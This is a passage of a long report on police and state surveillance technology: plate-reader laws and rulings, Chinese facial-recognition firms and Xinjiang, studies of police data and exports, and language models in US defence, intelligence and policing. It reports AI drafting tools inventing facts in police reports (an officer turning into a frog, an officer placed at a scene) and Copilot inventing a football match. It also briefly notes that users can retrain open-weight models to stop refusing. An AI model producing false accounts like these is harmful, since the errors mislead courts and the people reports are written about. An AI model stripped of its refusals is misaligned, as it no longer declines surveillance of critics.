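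State laws on plate data vary widely. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. Virginia has limited storage to 21 days and restricted out-of-state sharing since July 2025. California's attorney general reads state law as having barred police from sharing plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies since 2016. Some forces shared it anyway, and in October 2025 he sued the city of El Cajon. Police did not always follow the law in Illinois either, and the logs helped people find the breaches.

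#### Court rulings on warrants

Police do not need a warrant to watch a car on a public road, but it is hard to say how many cameras they can use before the records reveal too much about a driver's life. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts held that four cameras on two bridges did not reach that point, but said that enough cameras in enough places would.

Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued their city over its roughly 175 Flock cameras. The cameras had recorded one of them, Lee Schmidt, 526 times in about four and a half months. That is about four times a day, while police in *Carpenter* had obtained an average of 101 location points a day. A federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026, finding that the cameras did not yet capture the whole of a person's movements. The residents appealed. A Virginia appeals court had also overturned a lower court's decision to exclude Flock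 evidence from a criminal trial.

Under these rulings, courts could still decide differently as camera networks grow. The courts also assessed only the cameras within one city, whereas an officer using the nationwide search can follow a driver through many cities.

#### Evidence on crimes solved

Number-plate cameras have helped in some serious cases. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, police used Flock cameras to trace his hired car. Such cases do not show how often the cameras help.

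Flock's best-known claim is that its technology helps to solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. The figure comes from a 2024 study by company employees, who compared police forces' records of solved cases with their use of cameras. One of the academics who oversaw the work later told 404 Media that he was concerned about the quality of the data. Forces that buy many cameras may also differ in other ways, such as having more money for detectives, so the comparison cannot easily isolate the cameras' effect.

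Independent studies have found more modest results. In a randomised trial published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University found that police patrols using plate readers did not reduce crime in the areas they covered. Later work by Lum and Christopher Koper found some signs that larger networks helped solve car thefts and robberies. Neither study covered Flock's nationwide search. In 2020 California's state auditor found that 99.9 per cent of the 320 million plate images stored by Los Angeles police had not matched a wanted vehicle when the camera took them. An old image can still become useful after a crime, but only if police keep records of drivers, almost all of them innocent.

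### Who can see how police use the records

Outsiders know far less about searches of purchased phone data. Los Angeles police disclosed that they queried the Tangles and Webloc system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, but those totals do not show whom the police were looking for. Tucson's cases became public because the police described them in a request for state money. When Citizen Lab sent 96 information requests to European authorities, 39 British police forces would neither confirm nor deny that they held information about Webloc.

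Defendants may not learn of it either. The Texas Observer asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers whether they had seen Tangles mentioned in court records, and none gave an example. Police may rarely have used Tangles in cases that reached court, or they may have left it out of their reports.

Flock's logs are also limited, because an officer can enter a vague reason such as "investigation", and has an incentive to do so if they know journalists will read the log. But even a vague entry records who searched and when, so a council can ask that officer to explain it. City councils in Dallas and Durham, North Carolina, also approved purchases of Penlink's software, but they have no comparable public log to consult when the contracts come up for renewal.

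## Chinese AI companies and public security

People in China have few ways to find out how police use surveillance technology or to limit that use. The Communist Party directs the courts, censors the press and appoints the officials who run the police, so a police force that buys the technology answers mainly to its own superiors. In the United States, journalists obtained the search logs from Flock's cameras and revealed how police used them, and some city councils then cancelled their contracts.

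Chinese police make these purchases fairly openly. A finance ministry database lists nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including many police purchases of facial recognition. A Chinese police contract may therefore leave a clearer record than an American officer's free trial of Clearview, though the record limits the police only if outsiders can act on it.

### Business and police customers

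Megvii, founded in Beijing in 2011, first offered face matching to app developers, and the payment service Alipay used it to verify customers. Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong founded SenseTime in 2014, and the company supplied phone makers and photo apps. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists other uses of AI in China, including CloudWalk's face recognition at cash machines, LLVision's glasses for checking identities at public venues, and iFlytek's voice recognition in criminal hearings. The Temple of Heaven, a tourist site in Beijing, used face recognition to dispense toilet paper.

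Government soon became a major customer. Megvii earned nearly three-quarters of its revenue in the first half of 2019 from systems for cities, according to its share prospectus that year. That category included policing, but also traffic and building management.

### The companies' role in Xinjiang

Since 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China denies this and has described the detention camps as vocational training centres.

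Some of the software sold to Chinese police estimates a person's ethnicity from their face. Unlike face matching, which looks for a particular person, it can alert officers to someone they have no reason to suspect. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city far from Xinjiang, had run 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghur. It named Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk among the companies behind such systems. Megvii replied that it focused on "commercial not political solutions", and SenseTime said the relevant teams were not aware of its technology being used for profiling.

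Later documents made these denials less convincing. In December 2020 The Washington Post and the trade publication IPVM published a report of a 2018 test by the electronics company Huawei, in which Megvii's software could trigger an alarm when it detected a Uyghur face. Huawei said the system had never gone beyond testing, and Megvii said its products were not designed to label ethnic groups. The following month IPVM found patent applications from Megvii and SenseTime that mentioned recognising Uyghurs. Megvii said it would withdraw its application, while SenseTime described the reference as one example of what its algorithm could recognise.

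SenseTime owned 51 per cent of a security company in Xinjiang until April 2019. Megvii said the region provided about 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. The ownership stake and revenue figures do not show how police used the companies' products.

The evidence linking particular companies to particular detentions is much weaker. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that Xinjiang's police used to collect personal data and investigate people a central system had flagged. Human Rights Watch first linked Megvii to the app because the code included the company's face-matching tool, but later corrected its report because the tool was not operational in the app. A subsidiary of a state-owned defence contractor developed the app, so this central part of surveillance in Xinjiang did not begin as a commercial product.

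### How police data improves commercial software

Developers of face-matching software need many pictures of the same people from different angles, and police cameras provide far more such pictures than most businesses can collect. A company that processes police video might therefore also improve the software it sells to shops.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, 1,095 of which had won government contracts. They counted each company's new products in an official software register and used a program to sort the products by intended customer. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

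The economists could not see what data each company received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per resident in the prefecture, an administrative area that usually covers a city and its surroundings. They called a contract data-rich if, when the police awarded it, the prefecture had more cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

Any police contract can bring a company money and a better reputation. To separate the effect of data from these benefits, the economists compared companies whose first police contract was data-rich with companies whose first was data-scarce. The table shows how many more products the companies had released three years after the contract, after adjusting for trends that affected all of them.

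| Type of software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The 1.9 additional commercial products amount to about a fifth of what the companies had typically released before the contract. Companies released more products for both police and commercial customers, even though police work could have taken engineers away from commercial products. David Yang, one of the economists, suggested in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that this is because a company can use the same algorithm in several products at once. For example, an algorithm that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper around a store.

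The police did not award contracts at random. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the comparison group, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contract. The result also held when the economists excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a company's home province, where political connections might matter most. The data therefore probably had a real effect, though these checks cannot rule out a hidden advantage that began to matter only after the contract.

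The study counts products and does not measure their accuracy. The sorting program also identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 per cent of the time. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) interprets the police data as a form of state subsidy. But it notes that government bodies in other sectors still struggled to share data with companies, and that hardware and software problems limited automated camera systems.

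### Unrest and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it helps them prevent further unrest. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared unrest in each prefecture with police purchases in the next quarter.

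When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more cameras. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mostly reacting to it.

A local economic slump might both cause protests and change what the police buy. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but should give police no other reason to buy face-matching software. They predicted unrest from 18 local weather measures, such as rain and thunder, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Purchases also rose after predicted unrest.

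The main weather-based estimates were between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. The method would also fail if weather affected purchases in some other way, such as by damaging equipment that police then replaced. The economists found that weather alone did not predict purchases, which makes this less of a concern.

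Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so simply comparing prefectures that had more of it with those that had less would not show whether it reduced unrest. The study instead examined weather that usually brings more unrest. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had also bought more cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference.

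This result is less secure than the finding about purchases. Nobody controls the weather, but the police chose how much software to buy, and forces that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. It is also hard to tell from the data whether a protest never happened or just never reached the news. The results were similar for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest, so censorship is probably not the whole explanation.

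Even if the software reduces unrest, it may not prevent violence. The count of unrest includes demands for policy change, so part of the reduction may come from people who no longer dare to complain. The economists stress that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

AI companies that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, roughly half of them commercial, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

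Companies use police data to improve their algorithms and sell the results to businesses. They can then use the income and experience to develop better products for the police, though the evidence for this last step is indirect. Companies with data-rich contracts released more government software, but the police data may have made this possible, not their commercial work.

The same thing could happen in any country where a supplier is allowed to learn from an agency's data. The separate installations that Palantir describes should keep one customer's records separate from another's, though its engineers still gain experience. A contract that only forbids a supplier to copy the data would still let it reuse an algorithm trained on that data.

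### Exports

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and American companies to 57.

China might sell more of everything to autocracies, so the economists compared exports of surveillance AI with those of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Relative to these, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced limits on such sales, but a weaker form of the Chinese pattern was already present before the first announcement, in 2018.

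Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased the chance of a purchase by about 7 to 10 percentage points, though the lower estimate is fairly imprecise. They bought more Chinese weapons in those years too, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not change. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

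Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused the decline, because a government trying to keep power might both buy surveillance systems and weaken elections. They found a similar but less certain decline where such governments bought American systems. This suggests that a government's intentions matter at least as much as whether its supplier is Chinese or American.

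The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, and American companies may be less willing to publicise sales to autocracies. Some buyers were private companies, and the data do not show how buyers used the technology. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) studied its use more directly and found that Huawei technology helped autocracies carry out digital repression but had no such effect in democracies, where laws and independent institutions limit what governments can do with it.

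### Sesame Credit and the social credit system

Western accounts often confuse a commercial product with a government programme when they claim that China gives every citizen a single score that decides whether they can borrow or travel.

Ant Group, the financial company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015. It works partly as a credit score and partly as a loyalty scheme. People who sign up receive a score between 350 and 950, based partly on their payment history, and a high score can spare them the deposit on a hotel room or a rented bicycle. The central bank had invited Ant and seven other companies to prepare for personal credit reporting, but it licensed none of them individually. In 2018 it instead licensed a new company in which each of the eight held a small stake.

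China's social credit system, which the government set out in a 2014 plan, consists mostly of blacklists and records of whether companies follow regulations. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, but the government has not introduced a national score. The best-known blacklist names people who have not complied with court judgments, often orders to repay debts. People on it cannot buy plane tickets or the better train seats, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets.

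This blacklist linked the two systems. From 2015 the Supreme People's Court shared it with Sesame Credit, which lowered the scores of people on it, and Alibaba's shopping sites restricted some of their purchases. The company was therefore helping to enforce court orders. Debt collection is a much narrower aim than rating everyone's loyalty, but courts that answer to the party can also use the list against critics. After losing a defamation case, the investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he could not buy a plane ticket.

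### US trade restrictions

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to export American goods, software or technology to an organisation on the list. Twenty of the 28 were police and other government bodies. The other eight were companies, including Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision, and Yitu, which had won a face-matching prize from an American intelligence research body two years earlier. The department added CloudWalk in 2020.

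In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, shortly before the company planned to list in Hong Kong, and soon extended the ban to Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It postponed the listing but still raised about $740 million that month with help from Chinese state-backed funds.

The restrictions caused the companies some difficulty but did not stop their business. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek had rented access to advanced American chips it could not buy, and that SenseTime had obtained restricted components through intermediaries. Megvii never completed a stock market listing, though this may also have been due to weak demand and heavy losses across the industry.

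The restrictions make it harder for the companies to buy American technology and raise money from American investors, but do not prevent them from selling to Chinese police or foreign governments. They also cannot remove the advantage that companies gain from Chinese police data.

### China's facial recognition rules

China limits facial recognition through the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with the ministry that runs the police. The measures took effect on 1 June 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, calls them the country's first legally binding rules on the technology, although the supreme court had already told judges in 2021 how to handle civil cases about it.

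The rules give people some useful protection against businesses. An organisation must have a specific purpose and sufficient need to use facial recognition, tell people what it is doing, and assess the risks in advance. It may not make facial recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work. The rules forbid cameras that recognise faces in hotel rooms, public baths and changing rooms. An organisation that stores 100,000 people's faces must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

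People had won cases against companies before the rules existed. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou safari park in 2019 for requiring visitors to scan their faces. The courts awarded him about 1,000 yuan and ordered the park to delete his data, though he would have had much less chance of winning against the police.

China's facial recognition rules leave the police considerable freedom, though they do not exempt them by name. Facial recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security, which is the usual reason police give for installing it. Other laws can override several of the requirements, including those on notifying people and keeping data on the device. China's main privacy law also lets state bodies process personal data without consent when their legal duties require it.

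The new rules also do not apply to research or algorithm training in mainland China, so they do not restrict the use of police video to improve commercial software. General privacy law still covers this work. The police are among the authorities that check compliance, so they may have to inspect their own cameras.

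## Frontier language models in intelligence, defence and policing

Most of the software that Chinese companies sold to police did one job, such as matching faces or transcribing speech, but a large language model can do many. Developers train it first to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, then to follow instructions. A user can ask it in ordinary words to translate a letter, write a program or list everyone mentioned in a file. The companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, sell them mainly to businesses and the public.

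### What a language model adds to surveillance

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their staff can examine. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic, "The match is about to begin" and "Tomorrow is zero hour". Its linguists did not translate them until 12 September, so no analyst could assess them before the 11 September attacks. The messages were probably too vague to have revealed the plot.

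Language models, combined with speech recognition, can shrink this kind of backlog by transcribing, translating and summarising calls and comparing them with other files. Suppose a man says in a recorded call that he is staying "at my cousin's place by the harbour". NORA, the casino software, could link records only if they shared a detail such as a phone number. A language model could use the remark, together with a family tree and a list of addresses, to suggest where he is, though it might pick the wrong cousin.

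In 2023 the German Constitutional Court described practical limits on police analysis. Language models also remove much of what was left of those limits, because they can process free text and speech as well as databases.

### The cost of reading a million messages

Suppose an agency has a million messages from seized phones, intercepts or a data broker, averaging 150 words each, and wants a 30-word summary of each one. Suppliers charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each message is therefore about 200 tokens long, the instructions add perhaps 100, and each summary is 40. In total, the model takes in 300 million tokens and produces 40 million.

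When Anthropic released its small model Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Its larger Opus 4.5, released the following month, cost five times as much. A person might need two minutes to read and summarise a message.

| | Small model | Larger model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $300 | $1,500 | |
| Output | $200 | $1,000 | |
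| Working time | Hours, if many copies run at once | Hours, if many copies run at once | 33,000 hours, or about 19 people for a year |
| Total cost | $500 | $2,500 | $1.3 million at $40 an hour |

A classified system would cost more than these public prices, and messages in some languages use more tokens. But even at ten times the price, the small model would cost less than half a per cent as much as the readers. Transcribing calls is also cheap. OpenAI introduced a transcription service in 2023 at $0.006 a minute, or $6,000 for a million minutes.

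The low price also lets an agency search the same messages repeatedly. It can use a model to look for drug dealing one week and criticism of the government the next. An agency that had paid 19 people for a year to do the search would be unlikely to have them start again with a different question.

#### Errors at that scale

If 1 per cent of one million summaries contain a serious mistake, 10,000 people may have a false statement about them on file. Language models are particularly prone to hallucination, the developers' term for adding plausible details that the source does not contain. This happens because the models produce a likely continuation of the text instead of looking up a fact.

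Suppose 100 of the messages really discuss an attack. A model that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce 95 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones. An analyst could check them all in about 340 hours, so the model is still very useful. But nobody will look at the five messages it missed. The check also protects innocent people only if the analyst reads the original messages and not just the summaries.

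A model also tends to repeat its mistakes. It may misread the same slang in every message from a neighbourhood, whereas nineteen readers will misunderstand different things. Even a single mistranslation can lead to an arrest. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook's automatic translation turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and the police released him a few hours later.

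### How the models reached agencies

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase. It kept a ban on developing weapons and said it still did not allow communications surveillance. In June 2024 Anthropic made an exception that let selected government agencies use its Claude models for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for domestic surveillance. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, although its general terms forbade military use and espionage. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

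Language models reached classified networks through cloud companies and Palantir, which already had systems that the government had cleared for classified work. A policy change alone would not have put the models there. In May 2024 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to intelligence agencies in a top-secret cloud cut off from the internet. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that agencies could use Claude within Palantir's software on a network cleared for secret data. An agency that already used Palantir's software could therefore add a language model without choosing a new main supplier.

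Companies next adapted their models for government. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude Gov that June. Anthropic said that Claude Gov refused less often when given classified material. An intelligence analyst could not use a chatbot that declines to discuss secret documents, though refusing is sensible in a consumer product.

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded prototype agreements to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, so actual spending may be lower.

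Civilian agencies got the models for almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration announced one-year offers of ChatGPT and Claude for $1, and longer offers of Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. The suppliers presumably hoped that agencies would pay more once their staff depended on the products. Prices this low leave legislatures little spending to question, as with the sheriff's office that paid Amazon about $7 a month for face searches.

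### What agencies use them for in late 2026

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that opened in December 2025 with Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Three million military and civilian workers are eligible to use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Anthropic is not on the platform's list of suppliers, and by then was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its models.

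James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. He said there were roughly 80,000 users at the start of the administration. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. Weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so at least one of the numbers is out of date or counts something different. By either figure, more than half of the workforce appears to have tried it.

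These totals do not show what people do with the models. Harper describes the platform's purpose as back-office work and other tasks. For example, Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, documents that officials now use a model to help write the reports through which Congress oversees them. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, reported that ChatGPT on the platform is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Mazol said the department planned to extend the frontier models on GenAI.mil to its secret and top-secret networks. Some agencies already had models on classified networks through Microsoft and Palantir.

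There is less evidence of language models being used in intelligence. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public and commercially available material. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Marines on a Pacific deployment had used language models to translate and summarise foreign news. The Guardian and its partners reported the same year that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian messages and calls so that officers could ask it about people under surveillance. The news organisations could not establish whether the unit had started using it.

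The clearest official US record of a language model helping agents find particular people is Homeland Security's inventory entry for ELITE, the immigration officers' app. Agencies may well use models on intercepted messages too, since they have both, but no agency has published an account of this that shows how often the results were right.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Local police have published far more about their use of language models, partly because state laws give the public access to their records. The best-known product they use is Draft One, which Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched in April 2024. Departments can add it to cameras they already have.

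After an incident, Axon's software turns the camera's audio into a transcript. The officer enters the type of crime, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest. A version of ChatGPT then writes a narrative, with bracketed gaps for details the officer should add. It does not use the video, so it can report that a man said "I'm putting it down" but not whether he was holding a knife or a telephone. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate and copies it into the report.

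#### Whether the tool saves time

In its publicity, Axon quoted an officer whose department had cut the time spent on reports by 82 per cent. KQED reported that in Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. But officers may have chosen Draft One for simple incidents, and such comparisons can also leave out work on the rest of the report.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) avoided the first problem by randomly assigning patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, 42 to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The study measured the time from opening to submission for 755 reports.

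The trial found no significant difference in how long reports took with and without Draft One. A few reports stayed open so long that the simple average is almost useless. An analysis that reduces their influence estimates that reports were about 2 per cent faster with Draft One, with a margin of error from roughly 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. The results are therefore consistent with a modest time saving, but not with one close to 82 per cent. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no effect.

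The researchers suggest that officers already used templates for common incidents, and that much of the work lies in entering every witness and piece of evidence separately. The trial covered only one department, Manchester, and tested a product based on GPT-4, so a later version might do better. But other results have also been disappointing. EFF reported that Anchorage police dropped Draft One after three months because checking the drafts used up the time saved. The ACLU cites a 2025 study in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

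Axon's newer Form One has the simpler task of putting names and other details into the right boxes. After seven months of testing in Lafayette, Indiana, one officer wrote in an email that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because there were so many errors to correct. Forbes obtained the emails, and Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) discusses them. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

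Some officers find the tools useful. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, said AI drafting saved him six to eight hours a week. In a survey after a randomised trial at one agency, 48 per cent of the officers who had used AI believed it saved time. The ACLU suggests that correcting a draft may be more interesting than writing one, so time seems to pass faster.

#### Whether the reports are accurate

In the best-known error, a report from the same Heber City department stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a less obvious and more dangerous error, reported in a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington. Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene when the officer had not been there. The prosecutors refused to accept any narrative written with AI, warning that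 the consequences would be "devastating" if an officer testified to such an error.

In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers had 92 experienced police supervisors assess 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports about the same overall but less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile for accuracy. This finding is only suggestive, because the experiment included just 20 AI-assisted reports and the supervisors gave their impressions of accuracy without comparing the reports with the video.

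Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect of text based only on sound, yet they approved about 22 per cent of both kinds. The approvals are more worrying than the ratings, because a department that relies on supervisors to catch the tool's weaknesses is relying on a check that made no measurable difference.

#### The missing first drafts

If a report contains a false statement, a court may need to know whether the officer or the model wrote it. When EFF investigated in 2025, Axon's Draft One kept no copy of its original text, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

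Axon compared not saving Draft One's drafts to an officer using a word processor, who does not have to save every version. But the officer writes all of those versions and can be asked under oath what he or she meant. Draft One generates an account of the event, which the officer may read before recalling the event independently.

The remaining logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. Lafayette's police said they could not list the reports written using Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon itself tracked which reports used Draft One, and eventually gave police in Frederick, Colorado, a way to extract that information.

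In 2025, Utah passed a law requiring AI-assisted police reports to include a disclaimer and a statement that the officer has checked them, according to EFF. California passed a stricter law that October, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a disclosure on every page, according to Police1, and police must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, according to the California State Senate. EFF noted that Axon's Draft One, as it then worked, would not comply, so Axon had to change it or leave officers to save the drafts themselves. Elsewhere, whether a draft is kept still depends mostly on the supplier and the department.

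### Analysing case files

Police also use AI to search evidence. The phone-extraction company Cellebrite added a tool in 2025 that summarises chats and audio from seized phones, which can contain years of a person's conversations. In England, Avon and Somerset Police tested an Australian program called Söze on the evidence from 27 complex cases. The program took 30 hours to do work that was estimated to take one person up to 81 years.

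If such a tool works, it could help reopen old murder cases that no detective has time to reread. But the comparison does not show how much relevant evidence the program missed. Missing evidence that would have cleared the suspect could be especially harmful, because the defence may never learn that it exists.

Microsoft's Copilot, a widely available office chatbot, has caused an error in police intelligence. West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Its case cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable had not known that his staff were using Copilot in this way. He first told MPs that the error came from a web search, then acknowledged in January 2026 that Copilot had produced it. The error was one of several faults in the intelligence, so the ban may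 not have depended on it.

### Ordinary chatbots and state surveillance

Officials can also open an account with a public chatbot, which requires no contract. Most of the evidence of such use comes from OpenAI, which investigates and bans accounts that break its rules. It can see what users type but usually not what they do with the answers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described an apparent surveillance operation that originated in China. The users had ChatGPT correct code and write sales pitches for the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, a program meant to monitor social media. OpenAI found no sign that the program itself ran on its models. According to Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, the program apparently used Meta's Llama.

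OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two further plans. One user wanted promotional material for a "probe" to scan platforms such as X, Facebook and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used the systems. Other users tried to find out who funded a critical X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information.

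The company called these cases a limited snapshot of individual users, not evidence that Chinese agencies had adopted its models. It has an interest in the subject because it presents its products to the US government as "democratic AI", but it was fairly restrained about what it could verify.

#### What happened after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a better test of how much a supplier can prevent. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked for help wording a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

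The user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Communist Party, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The operators monitored and profiled people with AI, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which they ran on their own computers. OpenAI matched some of the claims to online posts and fake accounts. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have achieved little, since most of the posts OpenAI found had almost no views. Some other methods were more threatening, and according to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident.

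#### Models that no supplier can withdraw

DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama are open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. The developer cannot see what users ask that copy or cut off their access to it. It may attach conditions to the licence, but to enforce them it would have to discover a breach and find a court willing to act against a police force. Users can also train their copy to stop refusing requests.

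A police force that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely, unlike the data feeds that Geofeedia lost in 2016. However, the force will not automatically receive a better model, and it still needs posts, messages or records to analyse. Controls on access to data therefore remain effective even when controls on the model are not.

Open weights also help with oversight. An agency can analyse records without sending them to a company, and an auditor can test the exact version the agency uses, because that version changes only when the agency replaces it.

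### No single purpose to approve

A council that buys number-plate cameras knows roughly what they do, but when an agency buys a language model, each user decides its purpose with each request. A user can rewrite a parking notice and then, from the same account, rank the people at a demonstration by how often they criticise the police. An accurate privacy impact assessment of a general-purpose tool would therefore be either very long or too vague to restrict its users.

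Homeland Security's inventory partly avoids this by listing uses instead of products, but someone must first recognise that a new use has begun. Harper reports that by April 2026 GenAI.mil's users had created 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps. No central office could assess that many the way GAO assessed the airline screening system CAPPS II, against eight requirements.

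The product also changes after approval. ChatGPT handled only text when it launched in 2022. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that a version that accepted images could identify some people from their faces, and the company restricted that ability before release. In April 2025, users discovered that a new OpenAI model was surprisingly good at working out where photographs were taken. A city that had banned facial recognition could therefore license an office assistant whose ability to recognise faces depended on a setting the supplier controlled.

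Updates can also make a tool more accurate, so freezing an old version is not always safer, but they limit how long a test remains useful. NIST tests a particular face-matching algorithm, and a police force can insist on using that one. A department that relied on the Manchester trial would need to know whenever Axon changed the model behind Draft One, and repeat the trial each time.

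## When suppliers limit surveillance: Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

A company that can change its AI model or withhold the next version seems to have some power over the agencies that use the model. Earlier attempts to use this power had mixed results. Amazon suspended police use of its face-matching tool and social media platforms cut off Geofeedia's data, but police could turn to other suppliers. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have tried to set limits for military and intelligence customers, which spend far more than a police department. In Anthropic's case, the customer could also punish the company for refusing.

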